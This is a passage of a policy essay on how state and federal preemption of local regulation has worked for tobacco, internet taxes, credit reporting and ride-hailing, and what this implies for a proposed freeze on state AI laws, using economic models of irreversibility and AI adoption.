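Nevada's voters ended preemption through a ballot measure in 2006, but voters in Florida and Washington restricted smoking and left preemption in place. More than 70% of Florida's voters approved a constitutional amendment on secondhand smoke in November 2002, after years of failure in the legislature, but the state continued to bar local rules. Washington's supreme court ruled in 2005 that state law preempted stricter local smoking rules. The state's voters banned smoking in most public places the same year, but their measure did not mention preemption, so the court's ruling stood.

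Courts can also end preemption by ruling that state law never preempted local laws. South Carolina's supreme court did this in 2008, in a case about Greenville, and many localities then passed smoke-free laws. Mowery and colleagues report a similar outcome in Kentucky. This route is unreliable, because state courts in New Hampshire and Washington have read ambiguous statutes as preempting local laws. More such rulings may follow. In 2022, 18 states had a minimum age law for tobacco that did not mention preemption, and Dobbs and colleagues judged from court precedents that eight of these laws might still bar localities from setting a higher age.

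Colorado's restriction lasted much longer than 11 years. It dated from the early 1970s, and the governor signed its repeal in March 2019. Under the wording reproduced in Counter Tobacco's *Tobacco Point of Sale Preemption*, any local government that taxed or licensed cigarette sellers lost its share of state income tax revenue. The industry fought for decades to keep this rule, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Colorado Repeals Decades-Old State Law that Blocked City and County Efforts* (2019). Within about three years of the repeal, local voters had approved at least nine increases in tobacco taxes.

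Tennessee has restored local powers in stages. It partly repealed preemption for large cities and counties in 2015, and a 2022 law lets localities restrict smoking in bars, restaurants and music venues that admit only people aged 21 and over, which the state's own smoking law exempts. In 2021, by contrast, Florida took away local governments' power over the sale and marketing of tobacco while raising its tobacco age to 21, which was already the federal minimum.

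### Why repeal is slow

A bill usually has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber of the legislature and then get past the governor. Political scientists call these stages veto points, because failure at any of them kills the bill. If a repeal bill has a 70% chance at each of the five, its chance of becoming law in a given session is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and its supporters will wait about six sessions on average. If opponents can cut the chance at each stage to 60%, the average wait rises to about 13 sessions.

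These percentages are invented, and real legislative sessions are not independent, since one election can change the odds at every stage. But the calculation shows how modest lobbying at each stage can make preemption last years longer. The tobacco companies faced the same obstacles when they wanted preemption, and they got around them by putting the clause into popular bills. Once the clause was law, those obstacles made it hard to repeal.

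Preemption also weakens the people who would ask for its repeal. Residents who cannot get an ordinance have little reason to organize. Local debate and news coverage of smoking rules also tend to end, according to CDC. The record on advertising and youth access fits this account. By the time Delaware and other states had shown that repeal was possible, local campaigning on those two subjects had waned, and the states that removed preemption in that decade did so only for smoking. Preemption may not have been the only cause, because a 2001 U.S. Supreme Court decision suggested that federal law or the First Amendment might bar several kinds of local advertising rules anyway, so towns had less to gain from repeal.

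Local officials who want their powers back can often do little but ask for them. In North Carolina, several county boards of health passed resolutions requesting authority to raise the tobacco sales age to 21, according to Counter Tobacco. Crosbie and Schmidt describe how health groups slowly built a more effective response by running media campaigns, teaching legislators about preemption, forming national alliances and working more closely with lawyers. Much of this had to be in place before a repeal campaign could begin.

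Health groups can also split over repeal, as Minnesota's nearly did over preemption in 1997. When a repeal is part of a statewide smoking bill, dropping the repeal is an easy concession to opponents.

A preemption law might also last because people are content with it. At the end of 2009, 12 states still preempted local smoking rules. Two of them, Utah and Washington, had comprehensive statewide smoke-free laws, so their towns had less to add. The other ten had no comprehensive law. Some voters in those ten states may have preferred that, but they could not test a stricter rule in one town first.

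### Preemption with an end date

Lawmakers who have doubts about preemption sometimes make it temporary. The table shows five cases, which are too few to estimate how often temporary preemption is renewed. Preemption that expires quietly is also harder to find than preemption that an industry fights to keep.

| What the law preempted | Enacted | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required health statements in cigarette advertising (federal) | 1965 | 1 July 1969 | Congress replaced it with a broader ban that had no end date |
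| State and local taxes on internet access (federal) | 1998 | October 2001 | Congress extended it eight times, then made it permanent in 2016 |
| Extra state rules on some credit-reporting subjects (federal) | 1996 | End of 2003 | Congress made it permanent in December 2003 |
| Local smoking rules in Rhode Island | 2004 | 1 October 2006 | It expired |
| Local smoking rules in Montana | 2005 | 1 October 2009 | It expired |

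The U.S. *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) barred any government from requiring its own health statement on cigarette packs or in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. Only the advertising provision had an end date. As that date approached, both states and federal regulators began to act. In June 1969, the California Senate voted to ban all print and broadcast advertising for cigarettes.

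The industry then asked for preemption again and Congress granted it, as a lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the Tobacco Institute, told senators that the industry would accept an end to radio and television advertising by September 1970, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. The president signed the replacement law on 1 April 1970. It banned broadcast advertising and strengthened the pack warning, so the public did get something from the earlier law's deadline.

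The new preemption clause was wider than the one it replaced. The 1965 clause barred only requirements to include a "statement" in cigarette advertising. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-222* (1970) forbade any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" concerning the advertising or promotion of cigarettes. The old wording would probably have allowed a state to ban cigarette billboards, since a ban requires no statement, but the new wording did not allow this if the state's reason was health. The new clause was narrower in one respect, because it no longer bound federal agencies.

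The wider 1969 wording mattered most in a lawsuit that Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, filed against three cigarette makers in 1983 after she developed lung cancer. Her family continued the case after she died. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the 1965 clause did not preempt lawsuits for damages, since it only stopped legislatures and agencies from prescribing particular warnings. But the lead opinion called the 1969 wording "much broader" and reasoned that the duties a court enforces by awarding damages are also requirements under state law.

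Smokers therefore could not claim that a company's advertising after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, or that cheerful advertisements had undercut the official warning. They could still sue over deliberate lies, broken promises in advertisements, conspiracy to hide the facts, and failures in testing and research.

Few people seem to have expected in 1969 that renewing the preemption clause with new wording would close off a whole class of lawsuits. A Senate committee had reported that the new wording merely "clarified" the old. The cigarette makers had been in court over smoking since the 1950s but had apparently never used the clause as a defence before this case, and both sides told the Court that the 1969 change had made little difference to the clause's reach. Justice Blackmun found the lead opinion's reading "little short of baffling", and Justice Scalia thought the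 clause should have blocked more claims.

The same committee wrote that the clause would not affect state power over cigarette taxes, sales to minors or smoking in public buildings, and cities later used powers of this kind for their ordinances. In 2009 Congress gave back some of the powers it had preempted. The amended *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* lets states and localities restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising but not its content, so a city still cannot require its own warning.

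This partial return of power came roughly 40 years after the original end date. It was also limited by state law. At the end of 2010, 18 states had their own bans on local advertising rules, so a city in one of them might have needed the state legislature to act as well as Congress.

### Internet taxes and credit reports

The 1998 internet tax moratorium began as a three-year pause, the same length as the freeze on state rules for AI model development in a 2026 House bill. It barred states and localities from taxing internet access and from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). A grandfather clause let states that had taxed access before 1 October 1998 continue to do so.

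The three years ran out in October 2001, and the first extension did not become law until 28 November, according to the list of amendments in U.S. Congress' *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). The gap of a few weeks gave states little time to use their power. Further extensions followed in 2004, 2007 and 2014, and the Congressional Research Service (2015) counted eight in all by December 2015.

The later extensions had little to do with any review of the policy. Of the three that Congress passed in 2015, two were in spending laws and one lasted 11 days, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015). The House voted in June of that year to make the ban on access taxes permanent and let the grandfather clause expire, but the Senate had not voted on its own version by December. The permanent ban became law on 24 February 2016 as part of a trade enforcement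 act, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption*, after the original three-year pause had lasted more than 17 years.

Repeated renewal does not show that the moratorium was a bad policy. Members of Congress may have liked its results, and taxing internet access would have made it more expensive. But most states never had a chance to try such a tax, so evidence of its effects could come only from states that had acted before the cut-off date.

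An end date was more useful in credit reporting. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates the companies that compile people's credit histories, and it generally leaves state laws in force unless they are inconsistent with it. Amendments in 1996 barred states from adding requirements on certain subjects until the end of 2003. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003) that only these preemption provisions would expire, and that Congress could let them lapse, renew some or all of them for a set period, or make some or all of them permanent.

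By then lenders had spent seven years working under uniform rules. The mortgage industry warned Congress that credit could become tighter and more expensive if the preemptions expired, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Industry, Consumer Groups Clash Over Extension of FCRA Provisions* (2003). The argument had substance, since lenders used the system to get credit information across state lines. One House member who had supported the preemptions from the start said in Congress that they had widened access to credit and lowered its price. He wanted them extended, but not made permanent.

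Congress made the Fair Credit Reporting Act's temporary preemption provisions permanent in December 2003, a few weeks before they would have expired, and added preemption on identity theft, according to an update that month to the Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003). The approaching expiration had led both chambers to reopen the whole act and hold hearings on credit reporting and financial privacy (Congressional Research Service, 2003). In return for permanent preemption, consumers got new protections, as the final law placed new duties on banks, retailers, insurers and credit-reporting companies. Consumer groups could bargain for those duties because the industry needed a bill to pass, an advantage they lost once the preemption was permanent.

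An end date reverses the usual effect of veto points, because the side that wants preemption to continue must get a bill through every stage. The industries in all three federal cases did so. They had years to prepare, and they could warn about a specific problem, the prospect of differing state rules.

### Two bans that expired

Rhode Island and Montana let their preemption of local smoking rules end on schedule. Both states had passed smoke-free laws with temporary exemptions, and they barred stricter local rules while phasing the exemptions out. In Montana, the exemption for bars and casinos expired on 1 October 2009, the same day as the preemption.

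This design probably explains why the end dates held. A Montana bar owner would have gained little from extending the preemption alone, because the state's own smoking ban was about to apply to the bar. Legislators would have had to vote openly to keep smoking in bars, after owners had known the date for four years. By contrast, when the federal bans neared their end dates, there was no agreed national rule to replace them, and firms could argue that expiry would bring confusion.

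## When to regulate, and what preemption changes

Rhode Island and Montana could give preemption an end date because their legislatures had already chosen the smoking rule that would follow it. With a new product, legislators rarely know which rule they will want, and the product gets harder to restrict while they find out. The harm from a ban on state or local rules therefore depends on how fast governments learn what to do and how fast the product becomes entrenched.

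### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

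*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes one of Collingridge's examples, the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the effects are well known and change is difficult. Collingridge attributed the difficulty to interdependence. Other technologies adapt to the established one, he argued, so changing it means changing many others too.

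Since nobody can predict a new technology's effects, he advised choosing options that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones, and low fixed costs to high ones. His examples of technologies that are hard to correct included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, which took years to build and tied up so much capital that changing course was difficult.

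Croy objects that the cost of keeping a technology easy to correct is also unknown at the start. In 1908 nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or judged how much flexibility was worth the expense. Croy instead proposes developing varied options while knowledge is scarce, including some that are easy to correct, and narrowing them as evidence comes in. Applied to law, this is a reason to let several states try different rules.

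Since 1980, regulating new technologies has proved easier than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology often causes harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel releases. Controls can also come late. Americans began to clean up their cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Supporters of regulation often lose at first, but evidence of harm builds as an industry grows, and controls become cheaper as engineers work on them.

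Late regulation works only if the damage in the meantime is not permanent. The article also identifies three kinds of risk that have been harder to manage: those with a newly discovered cause, those that depend on how people respond to a product, and those from broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI fits the last two well, so the good record on air pollution offers only limited reassurance about AI.

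*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) argues that the severity of the dilemma also depends on human decisions and institutional frameworks. Preemption is one such decision, because it changes how many governments may act while the technology is still easy to change.

### The value of waiting

When a decision cannot be undone, it can be better to wait until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalised this idea in 1974 for the development of natural areas. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) restate the 1974 model in *Quasi-Option Value*. A decision-maker can develop the land in either of two periods but can never restore it. The benefits are known for the first period but uncertain for the second.

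The same reasoning applies to a new product. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow its sale, and a product once on the market cannot be withdrawn. Sales in the first period bring a net benefit of 10. In the second period the product is equally likely to prove safe, with a net benefit of 60, or harmful, with a net loss of 40. Allowing it at once is worth, on average,

10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 20.

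If the government keeps the product off the market for one period, learns whether it is safe, and then allows it only if it is, the average is

½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30.

Waiting is better, although it sacrifices the 10 from the first period. A government that ignored the chance to learn would value sales that began in the second period at ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10, compare that with 20, and allow the product immediately. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between this 10 and the 30 from waiting to learn quasi-option value, the gain from deciding later with better information. It works like a tax of 20 on immediate sale. If first-period sales were worth more than 20, the government should allow the product at once despite the risk. Fisher and Hanemann stress that irreversibility lowers the value of going ahead, but that other benefits can still outweigh that loss.

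According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn. The size of the gain is an empirical question. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified protecting more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

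Rules can be irreversible too. A firm that rebuilds a factory to meet a standard cannot recover the money if the government later drops the standard. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a policy that has such sunk costs but would prevent irreversible damage. The two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on the decision. The economist Sims adds political inflexibility to the sunk costs and notes that together they often matter more than the irreversibility of the environmental damage. In such cases the best policy is weaker than it would otherwise be.

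A moratorium on state AI laws differs from the kind of delay Arrow and Fisher advise. In their model, the land stays undeveloped while the decision-maker waits. During a moratorium, the product stays on sale and spreads. This keeps open the option of having no rule but makes it harder to introduce one later. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether a bad rule or the spread of a harmful product would be harder to undo.

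The argument also changes if governments can learn about a product only by letting people use it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. An oil company, for example, finds out whether there is oil under the seabed by drilling. Fisher and Hanemann thought that environmental decisions more often allow learning without development, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest.

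Dependent learning strengthens the case for some use, though not necessarily for unlimited use. Suppose that selling the product in a tenth of the market would reveal whether it is safe. The trial would bring 1 in the first period. If the product proved safe, the whole market would gain 60 in the second. If it proved harmful, the tenth that already used it would be stuck with a loss of 4. The average is

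1 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 4 = 29,

which is almost as good as learning for free and much better than the 20 from selling it everywhere at once. In a federal country, states that differ in what they allow could provide such a trial. If no state may restrict the product, the whole country takes part in the trial.

### Two models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of this kind for technologies such as generative AI. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Some sectors that have already switched would then be unable to switch back. They suggest that secondary schools may be one such sector, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from schools even if the chatbots clearly harm learning.

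Society does not know whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will. In the numerical example, a disaster initially has a 20% chance of ever occurring, with an average wait of 20 years if it does. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come is about 8%.

In that example, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

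*N* − *O* > *pλη* × [*O* / (*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N* / (*r* − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are what the sector would produce each year with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, *p* is the current probability that a disaster will ever occur, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the long-run loss if the sector were stuck with the new technology, where *r* is the interest rate, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and *δ* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output.

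Acemoglu and Lensman set the interest rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2%, and the probability of being stuck at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. For the safest sector, being stuck would do damage worth 50 years of the old technology's output, so the new technology would have to be 25% better at the start to justify the risk, but the two start out equally good. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years.

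Faster technological progress can mean that adoption should be slower. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the safest sector should switch after about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60. The model ties damage to capability, so a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster. With rapid growth, a short delay also sacrifices little compared with the future benefits at risk.

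Without regulation, firms would not follow this path. They bear only part of the damage, so they would adopt too early and perhaps in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. The ideal remedy is a different tax for each sector, but setting those taxes would require a great deal of information. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption but could not change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler policy also improves on having no regulation. It lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and bars high-risk sectors from using it until more time has passed without a disaster.

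These long delays depend on uncertain inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% chance of disaster by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk, to include lesser misuses. They call the uncertainty about such values huge. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that last assumption. In Gans's model, a regulator chooses how widely people may use AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out equals the share of full adoption it has allowed, so full adoption would reveal the harm for certain and a complete ban would reveal nothing.

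The table applies Gans's model to invented numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The regulator gives the second period a weight of 0.9. If it has no chance to learn whether AI is harmful, it should allow AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. In the last column, laboratory tests have a 50% chance of detecting any harm before the second period.

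| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning in the laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |

The percentages are the best levels of adoption in the first period. A regulator who puts the probability of harm at 28% would ban AI if nothing could be learned, since the expected first-period result is 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12. If AI can be withdrawn later, the same regulator should allow it fully, accepting the small expected loss in return for a 72% chance of finding out that AI is safe. That chance makes the second period worth 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65 on average.

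If adoption is permanent, the regulator should allow some use but not all. An optimistic regulator should allow slower adoption than if nothing could be learned, and a mildly pessimistic one should allow faster adoption. If laboratory tests are possible, both should wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman conclude.

Neither assumption about learning is right for every harm. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials. Gans argues that they work less well when harm depends on people's behaviour, as when students lose motivation because AI can do their assignments, or when a social media algorithm seems harmless at first but changes how people behave once it is widely used. The two models' practical advice differs less than their results suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion article, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit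 the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system at once or test it in a controlled setting, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

Supporters of a moratorium could reasonably cite Gans's model, which is the best theoretical support for letting AI spread before regulating it. But in the model, learning about harm is valuable only because the regulator can respond by cutting back use or, where adoption is permanent, by refusing to expand it. Under a moratorium with no federal rule, states would see the harm but have no power to respond.

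Even a regulator with legal power may lose the political strength to use it. Gans treats adoption as either reversible or not. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2024) treats it as becoming harder to reverse as the industry grows and turns market power into political power. He describes regulation as a race between policymakers learning about the technology and an industry gaining influence over them. That influence depends on the number and location of the industry's workers and other supporters, public sympathy and money. He points to the crypto industry, whose companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American election cycle.

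### The case against early rules

An early rule can be wrong because regulators still know little. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, notes that early efforts to regulate cyber activities sometimes overreached. It also notes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, so governments have less need to invent new rules than they did for space travel. This weakens the case for regulating quickly, at least for harms that existing law can address.

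Early rules can also protect the companies that happen to be first. Callander argues that the first firms in a market are also the first to gain political influence, which they can use to lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Newcomers then have a reason to copy that approach so that the standards cannot be used against them, and nobody develops the alternatives. The 2009 tobacco law similarly left existing cigarettes on sale but required companies to prove their case for new products.

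Regulation can discourage invention even before it takes effect. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Some of the abandoned inventions might have been dangerous, but the patent figures cannot show how many.

A mistaken rule would matter less if governments could easily repeal it. But the veto points that protected preemption laws would also protect a bad safety rule, and companies that had paid to comply might defend it to hold off cheaper competitors. The case against early rules is therefore stronger against permanent, detailed rules than against rules that expire or cover only a few high-risk uses.

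Governments can also act early without settling the details. Callander suggests creating an agency for AI, or assigning AI to an existing one, before the industry is strong enough to influence the choice. He asks how different finance might look if the United States had set up its consumer finance agency before the industry's malpractice. He acknowledges that industry might capture such an agency. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, recommends starting now to build the capacity to govern, because acting early and acting late both carry risks.

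For some harms, early action may be the only kind that works. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders is far more effective before the disease has spread, even though officials then know less about it. After a certain point, the same measure might fail no matter how many resources go into it. The comparison suits a harm that spreads quickly from one system to another, such as a flaw in a widely used stock-trading program. It suits slower harms less well, since a later rule can still reduce them.

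### How preemption closes the window

Preemption worsens this timing problem by reducing the number of governments that can try out rules and by giving the product more time to become entrenched before any of them can act. Either effect would be tolerable if the other were small, but together they can delay rules until the chance to regulate has passed.

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a good rule for some product would cost 1 to impose today, that the cost doubles every 18 months as the product spreads, and that the rule is worth paying up to 10. The cost reaches 10 after

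1.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 5 years,

and after that no government should adopt the rule, however well designed.

Nobody yet knows which rule works. Ten states are willing to experiment, and each has a 5% chance every year of finding a workable rule that any government could then adopt. The chance that all ten fail in a given year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one succeeds within five years is

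1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If a federal law freezes state rules for the first three years, the states have two years left before the window closes, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. If the freeze lasts ten years, the chance is zero, because the window closes five years before the states can start.

A freeze matters much less for a product that becomes entrenched slowly. If the cost doubles every five years, the window lasts about 16.6 years. A three-year freeze then makes almost no difference to the chance of finding a rule, and even a ten-year freeze leaves it at 97%.

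A rule also costs a state more if the state finds it late. The last column of the table therefore shows the rule's value of 10 minus its cost on the day the state finds it, averaged over all possible outcomes, with a failure counted as zero.

| Time for the cost to double | State rules frozen for | Chance of finding a rule in time | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | No freeze | 92% | 7.0 |
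| 18 months | 3 years | 64% | 2.5 |
| 18 months | 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| 5 years | No freeze | Almost 100% | 8.6 |
| 5 years | 3 years | 99.9% | 7.9 |
| 5 years | 10 years | 97% | 4.6 |

With fast entrenchment, the three-year freeze lowers the chance of success by less than a third but cuts the expected gain by almost two-thirds, because the cost of the rule has already risen from 1 to 4 by the time experiments begin. With slow entrenchment, the same freeze cuts the expected gain by less than a tenth.

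The length of a freeze therefore means little without a measure of how fast the product is spreading. State bans on local smoking rules that were later repealed had lasted 11 years on average. A freeze that long would exceed the whole window in the fast case and leave more than five years of it in the slow one. Renewals of temporary federal preemption matter for the same reason, since a three-year pause that Congress extends until year ten has the effect of a ten-year freeze.

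The example also assumes that other governments can adopt a successful rule immediately. If they needed two years to copy it, a state would have to find the rule by about year three in the fast case. Without a freeze, the chance of finding it in time would fall to 79%, and a three-year freeze would leave no time to look for it.

### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is federal work. During a freeze, Congress could fund research, require companies to report incidents, or set up an agency to test products. Suppose a federal agency has a 20% chance each year of finding a workable rule, four times the chance of any one state. In the fast case, its chance of finding one within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%, even if state rules are frozen throughout. That is slightly better than the chance under a three-year freeze with no federal work.

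If the agency works throughout and the states join in after a three-year freeze, the chance rises to 88%. Without a freeze, the agency and the states together have a 97% chance. So federal work can replace much of what state experiments would have contributed, but the freeze still lowers the chance. Preemption is most harmful in a vacuum, when nothing replaces the state rules.

A central agency may also learn better than the states do, because it can require companies to hand over information that a small state could not get. But under one national rule, researchers can't compare places that have different rules. Economists could measure how smoking bans affected restaurants because some towns had bans and others did not.

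The example may also overstate how well states experiment. State legislatures often copy one another's bills, and ten copies of one bill amount to a single experiment. If the ten states make only three independent attempts, their chance of success in the fast case is 54% without a freeze and 26% with a three-year freeze. A freeze destroys less when states are less likely to learn something useful, just as preemption prevented little in states where few towns wanted smoking rules anyway. Some of the state laws would also be bad, and the example leaves out the harm they would do.

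Now suppose the patchwork costs firms and their customers 0.5 a year in the example's units, so a three-year freeze would save 1.5. In the slow case, the freeze loses only 0.7, so preemption would be worthwhile. In the fast case, it loses 4.5, so preemption would be worthwhile only if the patchwork cost at least 1.5 a year. Even a ten-year freeze would be worthwhile in the slow case, since it would save 5 and lose 4.

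The dispute over preemption is therefore partly about two quantities that people could try to measure, the yearly cost of differing rules and the yearly increase in the cost of acting later. The case for a freeze is stronger if a product is spreading slowly and state rules are expensive, so people who agree about everything else can have good reason to disagree about a freeze if they judge these two conditions differently.

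State rules also become entrenched, as California's emissions rules did, and the example leaves this out. That entrenchment could justify a freeze on state rules if Congress were ready to write a national rule soon. It is a weaker reason for a long freeze with no national rule expected, because the product would still become entrenched in the meantime.

State experiments can also affect other states. A small state's rule is the kind of correctable decision that Collingridge recommended, because a mistake affects few people and neighbouring states provide a comparison. But if a large state regulates a product sold nationwide in a single version, manufacturers may apply its rule across the country. The experiment then has no comparison group, and residents of other states live under a rule their own legislators did not write.

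Tobacco, the best-documented case of industry-backed preemption, does not fit the example well. American cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963, about two decades before states began to preempt local smoking rules in the 1980s. Any early chance to regulate cigarettes had passed long before then. Officials missed it mainly because they knew too little in the first half of the century, which is Collingridge's problem, and not because higher levels of government had stopped lower ones from acting.

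Unlike the cost in the example, the cost of a smoking ban fell over time. As fewer adults smoked, restaurant owners had fewer customers to lose. People who had lived under smoke-free rules also came to support them. Preemption delayed local rules in Illinois but did not prevent them, since many localities acted after the state lifted its ban.

The delay still harmed bar and restaurant workers in unprotected towns, who went on breathing smoke for years, but it did not make smoke-free rules too hard to pass later. The tobacco record is therefore good evidence of how an industry obtains preemption and how long preemption lasts, but it offers little support for the claim that preemption can permanently close an early window for regulation. Testing that claim requires a product that was still new when governments lost the power to regulate it.

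## The same sequence in other products

Ride-hailing comes closest to such a product. Uber and Lyft were new when cities began to write rules for them, and many state legislatures overrode those rules within a few years. Local rules on soft drinks and e-cigarettes were also still spreading when some states preempted them. In two federal cases, vehicle emissions and labels on genetically modified food, preemption either left room for stricter rules or did the public little harm.

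### Ride-hailing

Most American cities required taxi drivers to have a special licence, often in very limited supply, and many also set fares. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, with Uber as the main example. Uber started service without settling whether taxi law allowed it, and reportedly ignored an order from San Francisco's regulators to stop.

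Then it tried to become too big to ban. In San Francisco and Los Angeles it cut fares by a quarter and paid drivers the difference. Yishan Wong, a technology investor, explained the logic using Airbnb, the short-term rental company. Lawmakers would need time to debate, pass and enforce a rule, and by then the company would be established worldwide and most people would support it. The late control that Collingridge saw as a problem for society was an opportunity for these companies.

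Uber used this strategy in 2015 against New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, who had proposed a cap on the company's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed customers a 25-minute wait and led them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

Where a city did not give way, the companies could go to the state. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report from two groups that campaign for workers, describes the fight in Texas. Uber and Lyft launched illegally in Austin and Houston in early 2014, and both cities had legalised them by that autumn. Austin later adopted permanent rules that included fingerprint checks for drivers. The companies spent $8.6 million on a ballot campaign to replace those rules, but voters kept them in May 2016. Two days later, both companies suspended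 service in the city.

In 2017 Uber had 26 lobbyists working on a Texas bill to override city rules. The governor signed it on 29 May, and Uber and Lyft were back on Austin's streets that day, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The table compares the state law with the city rules it replaced, as Borkholder and colleagues summarise them.

| Rule | Austin | Houston | Texas law of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
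| Drivers need a city permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fingerprint background check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit of 12 hours' driving in 24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on raising fares at busy times | Yes | No | No |

The state set some rules. Companies need a state permit, pay $5,000 a year to operate anywhere in Texas, and must run criminal background checks on drivers every year, according to Next City. But these requirements were weak, and cities could not add stricter ones.

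The ride-hailing companies had a better argument for uniformity than the tobacco industry, because a driver may well pick up passengers in both San Antonio and Austin. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017) presents this argument but adds that local rules had not clearly slowed the companies' growth. Taxis in Texas stayed under city rules, so the state law gave ride-hailing companies lighter rules than the taxis they competed with.

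Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 states that had removed some or all local power over ride-hailing by January 2018. They suggest that the companies wanted state laws not only for uniformity but also to keep drivers from being classed as employees, which only states and the federal government can decide. Experts estimated that treating drivers as employees would add 30% to the companies' operating costs. In 2015 Alaska's labour department told Uber that it had to pay into workers' compensation like any other employer. Two years later the legislature passed a law stating that drivers were not employees. Laws in 25 states presumed or declared the same.

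Preemption has also limited what cities can do about drivers' pay. Minneapolis set minimum rates in 2024, and Minnesota then overrode them with a lower statewide minimum of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute. The city's rates were 12 cents a mile and 20 cents a minute higher, according to Axios (2024). For a ten-mile trip lasting 20 minutes, the minimum is $19.00 under the state law and would have been $24.20 under the city's. Still, the state rates also cover drivers outside Minneapolis, and legislators expected the rates to raise drivers' pay by 20%. Laura Padin of the National Employment Law Project, who worked with groups that pushed for the law, called it a win with "a big compromise", according to Route Fifty's *Drivers score win against Uber and Lyft in Minnesota* (2024).

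Governments that kept the power to regulate could still use it years later. New York City capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, three years after de Blasio had backed down, and both New York and Seattle set minimum pay for drivers. States have also kept legislating, but Michigan Public (2024) reported that every state law on drivers' pay and protections up to then had included provisions that Uber and Lyft backed. In California the two companies spent $108.5 million on a successful ballot measure to exempt themselves from a state labour law.

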